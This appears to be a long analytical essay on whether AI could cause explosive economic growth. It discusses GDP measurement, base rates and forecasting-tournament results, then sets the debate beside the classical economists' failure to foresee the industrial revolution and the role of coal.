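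The example works only if people leave the land idle. If they covered it with houses or solar panels, GDP would rise. As American farming shrank, most of the workers it no longer needed went on to produce something else. Total output would stay flat only if people wanted less work or fewer things.

Vollrath thinks people would retire early. If productivity grew by 30 percent a year and wages by only 10 percent, someone who started work at 21 would be about four times as well off by 35 and could retire. Davidson replied that early retirement would not reduce output if machines did the work. Vollrath accepted this in principle, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

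In that exchange, he conceded that people may never be satisfied with their health, so they might keep building machines to do medical research, and that rival governments might keep buying weapons however cheap they became. He also agreed that poverty leaves a lot of room for growth. Average world income was about a sixth of the American average, and closing that gap would take seven years at 30 percent growth a year. Given these exceptions, his argument is a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but a weak reason to put the chance of explosive growth near zero.

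### Machines that build machines

GDP includes investment as well as consumption. If robots built more robots, factories and power stations, output could explode even if households bought little more than they do now.

The boom's effect on GDP growth would depend on the share of spending that went to the fast-growing goods. Suppose investment grows by 50 percent a year and consumption by 2 percent. If investment takes 20 percent of spending, the economy grows by 11.6 percent. To reach 20 percent growth, investment would need to take 37.5 percent of spending, and it would have to keep that share as machines got cheaper. In the two-good example, computing's share of spending fell. Investment in machines that can make almost anything, including more machines, is more likely to keep its share, provided the machines' owners still see some use for the extra output.

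Trammell finds this a powerful argument for explosive GDP growth. As evidence of how fast machines might eventually reproduce, he points out that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year if they have enough resources. His central guess is that growth would peak at a million to ten million times today's rate if people automate everything. But he is so unsure that the middle half of his estimates runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate.

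He also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, permanently limits growth before it rises more than tenfold. Adding the lowest quarter of his estimates for the other two thirds of cases (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) gives an even chance that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate, which is roughly the threshold most authors use for explosive growth.

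Some of those limits exist only because of how GDP is calculated. If governments banned people from renting out beaches, beach rentals would no longer count toward GDP or limit its growth. Measured growth could then explode even though people would be worse off.

### Who could be right about the world and wrong about GDP

A forecast of growth above 20 percent could be wrong even if the forecaster was right about the technology. AI might cure most diseases and make most of today's goods almost free while people spend their money on scarce new things. An economist who had forecast 3 percent growth would then be right about GDP, but might have badly underestimated how much life would change.

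This explains Vollrath's position better than that of most sceptics. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often cited slow adoption, and Moll and Imas also point mainly to obstacles in the economy itself rather than to how statisticians measure it.

Davidson, Musk and MacAskill all made their forecasts or bets about GDP or economic growth, so if growth stays low, they can't fairly say afterwards that they meant only technological progress.

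### What to measure instead

Trammell doubts that any single measure could replace GDP, and suggests choosing one to suit the question:

| Question | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is physical activity exploding? | Energy use | Efficiency gains could hide some of the growth |
| Are machines multiplying? | Numbers of robots, chips and power stations; tonnes of steel | A boom in one product may matter little |
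| Could production continue without people? | Share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital throughout its supply chain | Official data arrive late |
| Are people better off? | Health, free time, and what people would pay to reduce their risk of death | These could improve without any explosion in output |

Energy use is the hardest of these measures to dispute, because calculating it doesn't require comparing the value of different goods and services, such as computers and haircuts. If physical output grew by 30 percent a year and energy efficiency improved by 5 percent, energy use would still rise by 24 percent a year and double in just over three years. But energy use might not reflect major advances in medicine or software.

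The supply-chain measure could give earlier warning. When someone buys a coffee, part of the price pays the café's staff, part goes to its owners, and the rest buys beans, cups and electricity, whose producers divide their income in the same way. Economists can use input-output tables to trace all the money back to workers or owners. If the owners' share for a product reached 100 percent, its production would no longer need human labour at any stage. Trammell calculated these shares for American industries and told Epoch AI that they had barely moved, and that the split for semiconductors had always been about half and half.

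Forecasters could settle much of the argument by stating in advance how fast they expect physical measures such as the number of robots and energy use to grow, as well as GDP. If robots and energy use doubled every three years while GDP grew by 4 percent a year, those who expected explosive change would have been right about the physical economy even though GDP did not grow as they predicted. If all three grew slowly, the flaws of GDP could not explain why a forecast of rapid industrial expansion had failed.

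## Starting beliefs, base rates and the weight of absurdity

Growth of 30 percent a year sounds absurd to people who have always lived with 2 or 3 percent. This apparent absurdity is a reason for doubt if forecasts that sound this strange rarely come true. How strong that reason is depends on what else people know about the forecast and which period of history they compare it with.

### When sounding absurd counts against a claim

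The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds outlandish, without examining the argument for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed it in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). The heuristic usually works. For example, objects almost never fall upward, so people can safely ignore most reports of objects falling upward.

Yudkowsky described three situations in which a claim's apparent absurdity misleads. Someone may know a law that overrides appearances, as when calculating buoyancy shows that a helium balloon will rise. Abstract evidence, such as careful studies, may contradict a strong impression. Or the familiar pattern may not last, which Yudkowsky thought was normal for forecasts 50 years ahead. In 1913, American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for claiming that people would soon be able to send a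 human voice across the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky concluded that dismissing predictions because they sound absurd had worked so badly over the past few centuries that people would have done better to say "I don't know". Commenters objected that he was counting the absurd predictions that came true and ignoring the rest.

A standard way of scoring forecasts supports the commenters. It gives a forecaster a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Giving an absurd claim 1 percent brings a penalty of 4.6 if the claim comes true and 0.01 if it doesn't, while giving it 50 percent brings 0.69 either way. Always saying 1 percent therefore scores better than always saying 50, unless more than about 15 percent of absurd claims come true. But if 10 percent come true, saying 1 percent scores much worse than saying 10, so a claim's strangeness can justify a low probability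 without justifying one close to zero.

A low prior that rests on a base rate is different from the absurdity heuristic. An economist who points out that no country at the technological frontier has sustained even 10 percent growth in peacetime has compared the forecast with similar cases. Others can dispute the comparison, and the economist should change the estimate if AI removes whatever those cases had in common. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* illustrates the heuristic with a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and decides he needn't think any further. He could reasonably have started out sceptical, but he should have gone on to consider the evidence.

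The growth models correspond to the buoyancy calculation, but they deserve much less trust. Physicists have tested the law of buoyancy in every relevant condition, whereas economists have tested their models only in economies that depended on human labour. The models should therefore make explosive growth seem less absurd, but they can't remove all doubt.

### Two records of growth

Most economists start from the modern record, in which growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. Many people could have expected electricity, cars or computers to raise growth permanently, but none of these technologies did. That is a good reason to doubt the same claim about the next important technology.

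The record of steady growth is better evidence against a break in the next few years than against one at any time this century. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If it hasn't happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). After 150 years of steady growth, it gives a break about a 4 percent chance by 2033 and a 33 percent chance by 2100. Both figures are too high for explosive growth, because the rule starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and because most breaks would be much smaller than a jump to 15 or 30 percent growth.

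The longer record points the other way, since growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. Michael Kremer's 1993 study combined population estimates going back a million years with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. David Roodman, who later modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study output over such a long period.

Hanson and Roodman describe the acceleration differently. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into hunting, farming and industrial modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate. On this view, growth jumps when a new mode begins. In the 2000 version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson concluded that if the next transition resembles earlier ones, the world economy "could see a very dramatic change within the next century".

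In models like Roodman's, growth tends to speed up continuously as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the current doubling took 23 years and each later one took 30 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 77 years. A real economy would hit some limit first, but growth could become explosive before it did.

The past half-century doesn't fit that pattern. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that extending the long-run trend implies massive acceleration over the coming century, but recent growth has fallen far behind the trend. Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns all ended in a burst of innovation, but accepts that this one could be different.

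People who agree on the history can still derive very different base rates from it. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, the world's population rose from a few million to about a billion, or roughly eight doublings, and output probably doubled about as often. The industrial revolution then switched the economy to a much faster mode of growth. One switch in 118 centuries suggests a chance of just under 1 percent per century. But if switches depend on how much the economy has grown, the rate is one per eight doublings. A century of 3 percent growth contains 4.3 doublings, so the chance of a switch in that century is 1 − e^(−4.3/8), or about 40 percent. Both estimates rest on a single event, and the data can't show which way of counting is right.

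### How bad the old data are

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so the economist Brad De Long estimated it by combining population estimates with crude guesses at income per person. Hanson and AI Impacts both start from De Long's series, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

Small growth rates are also sensitive to errors in the data. If an estimate of world output in the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, average growth over the following thousand years changes by about 0.07 percentage points a year. That is more than twice the 0.03 percent that Davidson and Benjamin Jones discussed as a possible rate for the ancient world. Discarding such figures weakens the case for continuous acceleration, but it also removes some evidence against it, because growth in that period seems to have fallen below the trend. In the discussion of *Does economic history point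 toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

These problems do not cast doubt on the overall rise in growth. Eight doublings in 11,800 years is average growth of about 0.05 percent a year, and no plausible correction brings that near today's 3 percent. The precise curves, and the dates people get by extending them, are much less reliable.

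The long record also supports explosive growth only if whatever caused the past acceleration could return. Davidson argues that the cause was a feedback loop between output, population and ideas, and that AI could restart it. Someone who accepts that theory has reason to use the 10,000-year record rather than the past 150 years, and someone who rejects it has reason to do the opposite, so choosing a base rate already involves taking a position on the argument.

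### Why a good argument may not bring people together

Bayes' rule shows how much a new argument should change a person's mind. It multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely they would be to hear the argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false.

Suppose people are three times as likely to come across a persuasive case for explosive growth if such growth is coming than if it isn't. The ratio is only three because clever people can also make a persuasive case for something false. Coming across such a case would move someone with a prior of 1 percent from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 percent, and someone with a prior of 30 percent from odds of 3 to 7 to odds of 9 to 7, or about 56 percent.

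| Evidence | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One argument with a ratio of 3 | 2.9% | 56% |
| Two independent arguments of this strength | 8.3% | 79% |
| Five independent arguments of this strength | 71% | 99% |
| One observation with a ratio of 100 | 50% | 98% |

The first argument widens the gap between the two people from 29 to 53 percentage points, although both respond to it correctly. Continued disagreement is therefore weak evidence that either side ignored the other. Five such arguments would persuade both people, but only if the arguments were independent. The main arguments for explosive growth all assume that machines can replace human labour, so a person who doubts that will discount all of them.

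Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that people will never agree about priors, and that science progresses by finding evidence strong enough to overwhelm those priors. This can take a long time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

### The 2022 tournament

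The Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring people's views closer together in 2022 with a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on risks to humanity. Participants shared their arguments and could earn rewards for explaining them well and for predicting what the other group would say. One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in any year by 2100.

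In *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay for Asterisk, Clancy reports that the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent, so the gap between the groups widened.

The gap is less secure than it looks. Rose Hadshar and the Institute published the final forecasts of participants who also completed a survey after the tournament, along with their answers to the survey:

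| Median probability (number of people) | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% in a year by 2100, in the tournament | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| The same question, in the later survey | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070, in the later survey | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070, in the later survey | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |

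The 25 percent in this table comes from only five AI experts. In a later survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5 percent, close to the superforecasters' median. That survey offered no rewards for accuracy, so respondents may have taken less care. Even so, the tournament doesn't reliably show that AI experts in general considered explosive growth ten times as likely as superforecasters did.

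The third row is stranger because the survey defined transformative AI as the same event, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent. The AI experts gave this event a median probability of 15 percent by 2070 but 5 percent by 2100, though it can't be more likely to happen by the earlier date. Some may have overlooked the definition and relied on their own idea of "transformative AI". Others may have found powerful AI easy to imagine but growth above 15 percent absurd. Either way, the wording seems to have affected the forecasts more than the extra 30 years did, and it affected AI experts at least as much as superforecasters.

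The last row helps separate doubts about AI from doubts about its effects. Artificial general intelligence here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15 percent was about 30 percent of their median for such AI, while for AI experts the figure was 75 percent. These ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the superforecasters had doubts about both the AI and its effects.

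### The adversarial collaboration

Perhaps the participants had too many questions to consider any one of them properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the Institute found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community.

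Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, or 20 to 80 by Clancy's account. They read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast had moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' from 25 to 20 percent. Many said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than what they heard during the project.

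These percentages are the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The collaboration is only indirect evidence about explosive growth, because someone can expect very fast growth and little danger, or the reverse. It is better evidence about why people fail to persuade each other.

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

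The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why past trends won't continue.

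Another commenter replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, however hard the position is to defend. That is a fair reason to lower a forecast. If an argument needs five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 33 percent chance of being right. But such an argument should still raise the estimate of someone who started at 1 percent, unless they think its steps are much weaker than they look.

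### Clancy's explanation

Clancy thinks years of debate have achieved so little because "our arguments are weak." People start with beliefs formed over a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI, and the arguments don't give them enough reason to change their minds. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth passes 20 percent and heads towards infinity under some assumptions but stays ordinary under others, so readers can keep whichever conclusion they already held.

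He recognises that this explanation can become circular, because it is true by definition if a weak argument means one that fails to persuade. It becomes testable if we assume that people respond to the same arguments in the same way and differ only in their priors, since both groups in the tournament should then have changed their odds by the same factor. The superforecasters roughly halved their odds. The same change would have lowered the AI experts' median from 25 to 14 percent, but it didn't fall at all. This result is fragile because there were so few AI experts, though it suggests that the groups also disagreed about how good the arguments were.

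The adversarial collaboration supports Clancy more strongly. The participants understood each other but still disagreed, and their disagreements reflected general views about how the world changes. Events by 2030 also seemed unlikely to bring them much closer. The Institute expected the answer to one of the most informative questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them.

Other explanations focus on the economics. Coey attributes the divide largely to disagreement over how much bottlenecks limit production. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions and argues that each yields predictions people can already test.

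These explanations are compatible with Clancy's. Economists have measured some of the relevant quantities so poorly that reasonable people can choose very different values, and prior beliefs probably influence the choice. One such quantity is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and modest differences in it greatly change the predicted gain in output. Better measurements would reduce the influence of prior beliefs on the result.

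Clancy's account fits less well for people who haven't fully considered the argument. Cunningham admits to having been one of them for two years, and found the argument strong enough after thinking about it.

Clancy also takes a side in the dispute. When he introduced the 2023 debate in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, he called growth of 20 percent or more "pretty unlikely". His explanation neither depends on that view nor supports it. If the arguments are weak, they give no one much reason to move towards 2 percent growth or away from it, so the question is which starting belief was better.

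### How each side explains the other's error

Moll and Imas think the main mistake people in the AI industry make is generalising from their surroundings. Someone who watches AI take over most of the programming in their office may assume that hospitals and building firms will soon be just as automated. Moll and Imas also suggest that some people reason towards conclusions they want, or are too impressed by the elegant mathematics of growth theory.

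There is some evidence for the first charge, since AI has spread fastest in software and many of the boldest public forecasts come from people who work at AI companies. But the charge can't explain the whole case for explosive growth, because neither Hanson nor Davidson worked at an AI company when they made it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress was 5.3 percent, so most of them did not assume the whole economy would change as quickly as software.

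The charge about mathematics is harder to support. Nordhaus and Charles Jones worked with the same sort of equations and remained doubtful, so people who use these models don't inevitably come to believe the forecasts.

Some people have financial motives to predict explosive growth. AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect an economic transformation, and Besiroglu runs a company that aims to automate all work. *Why smart people make weak arguments* proposes discounting hype from people who benefit when others believe it, but adds that critics whose livelihoods AI threatens also accept weak arguments. Its examples of such critics are intellectuals and artists, not economists.

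A motive shows only that someone could be biased. Better evidence would be whether people changed their views when their interests changed. Besiroglu already considered explosive growth likely, given sufficiently capable AI, two years before founding the company. Jones and Tonetti were circulating their paper months before Jones joined Anthropic in June 2026, and they kept its subtitle about weak links taming the growth explosion when they reissued it in November. Two cases prove little, but neither fits the idea that people simply adopt whichever view benefits them financially.

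The opposite accusation is that economists rely too much on past trends. The survey by Karger and colleagues is direct evidence that many sceptics do rely on them, since both economists and superforecasters cited past growth as a reason for doubt.

They are not necessarily wrong to do so. The Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions for *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Forecasters could also be too optimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the relevant experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups, however, underestimated how fast AI would advance.

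Relying on trends doesn't always favour sceptics. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that cautious people once had good reason to distrust forecasts of human-level AI, because these rested on hunches and fragile chains of reasoning, but that this may no longer be true. AI's abilities now follow measurable trends that are rising steeply, while economic growth is still near 2 percent. Someone who extended both trends would expect very capable AI and ordinary growth, which is roughly what most of the surveyed economists forecast for the rapid scenario. Extending the trends can't show whether AI progress will eventually break the trend in growth.

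The claim that economists doubt explosive growth to protect their reputations has the least supporting evidence. Nordhaus's warning about science fiction suggests he expected some resistance, but a leading journal published his paper.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect a wish to fit in, but it can also be reasonable to treat the opinions of informed people as evidence. Williams (2026) uses that reasoning in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* to argue against dismissing forecasts of radical change, because many knowledgeable people, including some with impressive forecasting records, take them seriously. Researchers could test for reputational pressure by randomly assigning economists to sign their forecasts or submit them anonymously. If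 those who signed gave much lower probabilities of explosive growth, concern for their reputations would be a likely reason.

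## The classical economists and the industrial revolution

Smith, Malthus, Ricardo and Mill expected British growth to slow and eventually stop. Instead, income per person rose about sixteenfold between 1700 and 2001, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. McCloskey (2009), in *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories*, quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's scornful remark that Malthus and Ricardo had "lived at the threshold of the most spectacular economic development ever witnessed" and seen only a worsening struggle for bread. If economists failed to recognise one great acceleration while it was under way, their doubts about another may deserve less weight. That depends on why the classical economists were wrong and how closely their position resembled that of economists today.

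### What they expected

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described what economists came to call the stationary state. A country that had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and position allowed could grow no richer, and its wages and profits would probably be very low. Smith thought Holland was close to this point. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and the English government at 3, which suggested that Holland had fewer profitable investments left. England had further to go, but Wrigley (2003) observes in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Smith saw no prospect of its avoiding the stationary state.

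Smith was more cheerful about the recent past. He argued that England produced much more than it had a century earlier, and mocked the pamphleteers who kept announcing its decline. He also noticed machines, and told a story about a boy who tied a string to the valve of an early steam engine so that it would open by itself and leave him free to play. He observed that British manufacturers had gathered in the coal districts, though he attributed this to the effect of cheap fuel on the cost of labour.

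Adam Smith's most striking example of technical progress was the watch. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) highlights his claim that watch prices might have fallen by 95 percent in a century. The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda checked this against prices from 1685 to 1810 and found a fall of about 1.3 percent a year, or roughly 75 percent over a century. Smith exaggerated, but he had clearly seen sustained technical progress in at least one trade.

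Malthus illustrated the limit with numbers in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He started with seven million people in Britain and supposed, generously, that farmers could double the food supply in 25 years and then add the same amount every 25 years. Unchecked, the population would double every 25 years. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. On these assumptions, annual growth in the food supply falls from 2.8 percent in the first 25 years to 0.9 percent in the last 25. Malthus accepted that trade and manufacturing had expanded rapidly, but thought this had done little for labourers, who spent most of their wages on food. By the second edition, in 1803, he was more hopeful that they could escape poverty by having fewer children.

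Ricardo argued in 1817 that growth would end. As population rose, farmers would have to cultivate poorer land or work existing land harder, so each extra bushel of grain would take more labour. Employers would have to pay higher money wages to keep workers fed, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He attributed this to "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". He expected better machinery and farming methods to interrupt the fall in profits from time to time, but not to stop it permanently.

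In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter conceding that machinery could harm workers. In a letter that year, he imagined machines that could do all the work people did. He concluded that there would be no demand for labour and that only owners of capital could buy anything. He did not ask how fast such an economy could grow, perhaps because land was the scarce input in his theory.

Mill is harder to classify. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that human power over nature would keep growing with no foreseeable limit. But he also thought that diminishing returns must eventually affect manufacturing, because its materials came from the land, and that Britain was already on the verge of the stationary state, in which growth ends. He rather welcomed this, hoping that people would spend less of their lives trying to get ahead of one another. McCloskey infers that technical progress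 gave Mill little hope. The *Principles* supports a milder reading, in which invention continues but only postpones the end of growth.

### Whether Smith overlooked it

At a conference in Glasgow marking the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger said that Adam Smith had been "totally unaware" of the technological changes around him. Kindleberger (1984) recalled in *The Adam Smith Address: Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?* that the historians Asa Briggs and R. M. Hartwell strongly protested this claim.

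John Clapham had made the same complaint in 1913, when he wished that Smith had gone a few miles from his home in Kirkcaldy to see the Carron ironworks boring its cannon, instead of writing about a "silly pin factory". Kay (2019), in *Adam Smith and the Pin Factory*, replies that Smith could not have seen this, because the works started making the guns Clapham had in mind only after *The Wealth of Nations* came out.

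Other dates also help explain why Smith did not foresee the industrial revolution. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine only seven years before *The Wealth of Nations* appeared in 1776, and James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work that same year. Watt had repaired instruments at Glasgow University while Smith taught there, but he made his major improvement to the steam engine in 1765, after Smith had left. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, believes that Smith's contemporaries were equally unaware of what was coming.

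Caton (1985), in *The Preindustrial Economics of Adam Smith*, makes a more serious criticism, arguing that Smith's theory of prices left out the main feature of industrial markets, in which new technology keeps reducing unit costs. The watch example shows that Smith knew prices could fall this way, but he did not build a theory of growth on this observation.

In *Adam Smith*, Rothschild (2020) suggests that readers look for the wrong revolution in *The Wealth of Nations*. About a third of Smith's book concerns empire and long-distance trade, which were changing dramatically as he wrote. His failure was therefore narrower than Kindleberger's phrase implies. Smith saw machines improve and goods get cheaper, but gave no sign of expecting this to make the whole economy grow faster.

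### People who expected more

Some of his contemporaries expected more. Richard Price, a preacher and insurance actuary, wrote in 1787 that "it is the nature of improvement to increase itself", and saw no limit to the process. In 1802, the chemist Humphry Davy looked forward to a "bright day" that he thought was already dawning.

The historian Thomas Macaulay made a more specific forecast in 1830, when he reviewed a gloomy book by the poet Robert Southey. In the review, which Econlib reprints, he imagined a Britain of fifty million people in 1930, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. By 1913, the population of the United Kingdom had reached about 46 million, and income per person had almost tripled since 1820.

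Macaulay's forecast was broadly right, but it rested partly on a mistaken view of past growth. He believed that the population had grown tenfold and wealth a hundredfold, which would have made each person ten times richer. He gave no clear starting date, but Maddison's estimates show income per person rising only about 75 percent between 1600 and 1820. His forecast also required much less than explosive growth, since a population of fifty million by 1930 implied population growth of under 1 percent a year.

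The mathematician and engineer Charles Babbage came closest to the modern argument, in which machines act as extra workers and ideas produce further ideas. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he wrote that steam power had already added "millions of hands" to the population of Britain, and that the more people knew, the more they could discover. He also saw that coal might run out, and suggested the tides and Iceland's hot springs as other sources of power.

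These writers are easy to find now because events proved them right. Judging whether optimists forecast better than economists would also require counting the optimists who were wrong. None of the four passages gives a rate of economic growth, so a reader who believed them could not have known whether to expect growth of 1 percent or 10 percent a year.

### How slowly growth rose

Nicholas Crafts's 1985 estimates, which he later refined with Knick Harley, removed most of the conspicuous jump in growth that historians once believed the classical economists had missed. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated that output per person began growing at more than three times its earlier rate after 1785. They put the total increase between 1760 and 1831 at 87 percent, while Crafts put it at less than 30 percent.

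Stephen Broadberry and co-authors later estimated English output back to 1270. They found average growth per person of 0.20 percent a year up to 1700, then 0.48 percent in Britain between 1700 and 1870, broadly in line with Crafts and Harley. The table combines Crafts's estimates, as Wrigley reports them, with Maddison's for later years:

| Period | Estimate by | Annual growth per person |
|---|---|---|
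| 1700–60 | Crafts | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | Crafts | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | Crafts | 0.35% |
| 1801–31 | Crafts | 0.52% |
| 1820–50 | Maddison | 1.0% |
| 1850–70 | Maddison | 1.6% |

Smith published his book during two decades in which output per person hardly grew. Ricardo published after about 16 years of growth roughly 0.2 percentage points above the early eighteenth-century rate. That would have made people about 3 percent richer than the older trend implied, a difference a bad harvest or a war could easily hide.

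Neither of them could look up the figures. Britain held its first census in 1801 and had no national accounts. Smith also distrusted such calculations. *Adam Smith's Wealth of Nations and Economic History* (Manioudis and Yiardoglou, 2026) quotes his remark that he had "no great faith in political arithmetick" and links it to the unreliable collection of statistics at the time.

Population growth hid part of the change. Suppose the supply of land is fixed, land receives a share τ of income, and capital grows at the same rate as population. Output per person then grows at

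g_y = g_A − τn

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and n is that of population. If land's share is 30 percent, Crafts's figures imply that technology improved by 0.42 percent a year in 1700–60 and 0.64 percent in 1780–1801. Technical progress became half as fast again, but output per person grew hardly any faster, because population growth had risen from about 0.4 to 1 percent a year. In Malthus's time, more people were absorbing most of the gain, much as he said they would.

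Mill had less excuse, because income per person had nearly doubled in the fifty years before 1871, when he published the last edition of his *Principles* in his lifetime.

Some historians think Crafts and Harley's growth rates are too low. McCloskey objects that they imply no productivity growth in glass, chemicals, shoemaking and several other trades whose histories record plenty of it. New products, which these estimates capture poorly, are another possible source of error. The LessWrong essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* nonetheless opens by declaring the gradualists won the debate two decades ago. Kelly and Ó Gráda's work on watches, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, also suggests that growth began gradually, in the seventeenth century.

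McCloskey's evidence makes the economists look less observant, because they could have studied workshops, patents and prices, but it does not show that they overlooked rapid growth in the whole economy. Productivity in cotton grew about as fast as it later would in the computer industry, but cotton was a small part of the economy. According to the historian Goldstone, Crafts found that steam, too, contributed little to overall growth before 1830. An economist who said in 1800 that the new machines were confined to too few industries to transform national output would have been right until about 1830.

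### How coal removed the limit

In a column for VoxEU, Wrigley argues that the classical economists had "an excellent reason" to rule out prolonged growth. Labour and capital could increase, but land could not, and nearly everything people made depended on it. Land supplied their food, wool and timber, the fodder for their horses, and the wood they burned to smelt metal. Producing more of one left less land for the others.

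Wrigley restates this as a limit on energy. Plants capture only a few thousandths of the sunlight that reaches them. Sunlight falling on the United Kingdom delivers as much energy each year as 22 billion tons of coal, but plants could have stored at most about 40 million tons' worth, and people could use only part of that. In 1913, British miners dug up 287 million tons of coal, which held seven times as much energy as all the country's plants could have captured in a year.

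Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it let people draw on a store of energy instead of relying on each year's plant growth. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* reports that replacing the coal Britain used in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the island. Using charcoal to make as much iron as ironmasters produced in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees.

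The change took centuries, as Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show:

| Period | Energy used per year, in terajoules | Coal's share | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 11% | |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 79% | 1.6% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 92% | 2.6% |

At first coal supplied only heat. People and animals still did most of the mechanical work, and they needed food and fodder from the land. Steam engines turned heat into motion, which let mine owners, manufacturers and eventually railway companies replace muscle with coal.

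Until then, history gave good reason for pessimism. The Dutch had built the most productive economy in Europe, helped by large deposits of peat, and a third of them lived in towns by 1700. Their growth then stalled. The historian Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's view that almost until the middle of the nineteenth century it was "still reasonable" to fear that England's growth would stall too. *The Industrial Revolution*, a much older history, also defends Malthus, saying his view of the food supply was justified as far as anyone could then forecast.

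Stern (2020) notes that economists and historians remain divided about the importance of coal. McCloskey, who titles one chapter "Not Even Coal", instead credits a new respect for ordinary people and their inventions. Coal also could not directly supply food. Britain eventually imported much of its food and nearly all its cotton, paying with manufactured goods. Ricardo had recognised that trade offered a way around the land limit, and he argued for free grain imports because they would keep profits from falling.

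Wrigley's account requires only that growth could not have continued for so long without a source of energy other than the annual harvest, not that coal caused the industrial revolution by itself. Calculations of how much woodland would have been needed to replace coal strongly support this weaker claim.

The strongest comparison with AI is between land and labour. Land limited the old economy because people could not make more of it, and coal reduced how much they needed. Labour limits the modern economy for the same reason, and sufficiently capable AI would let people replace it with machines, which they can make. The classical economists were right that land limited growth, but their forecast failed because people found a way around that limit. Today's economists could likewise be right that tasks requiring people limit growth, but misjudge how long this will last.

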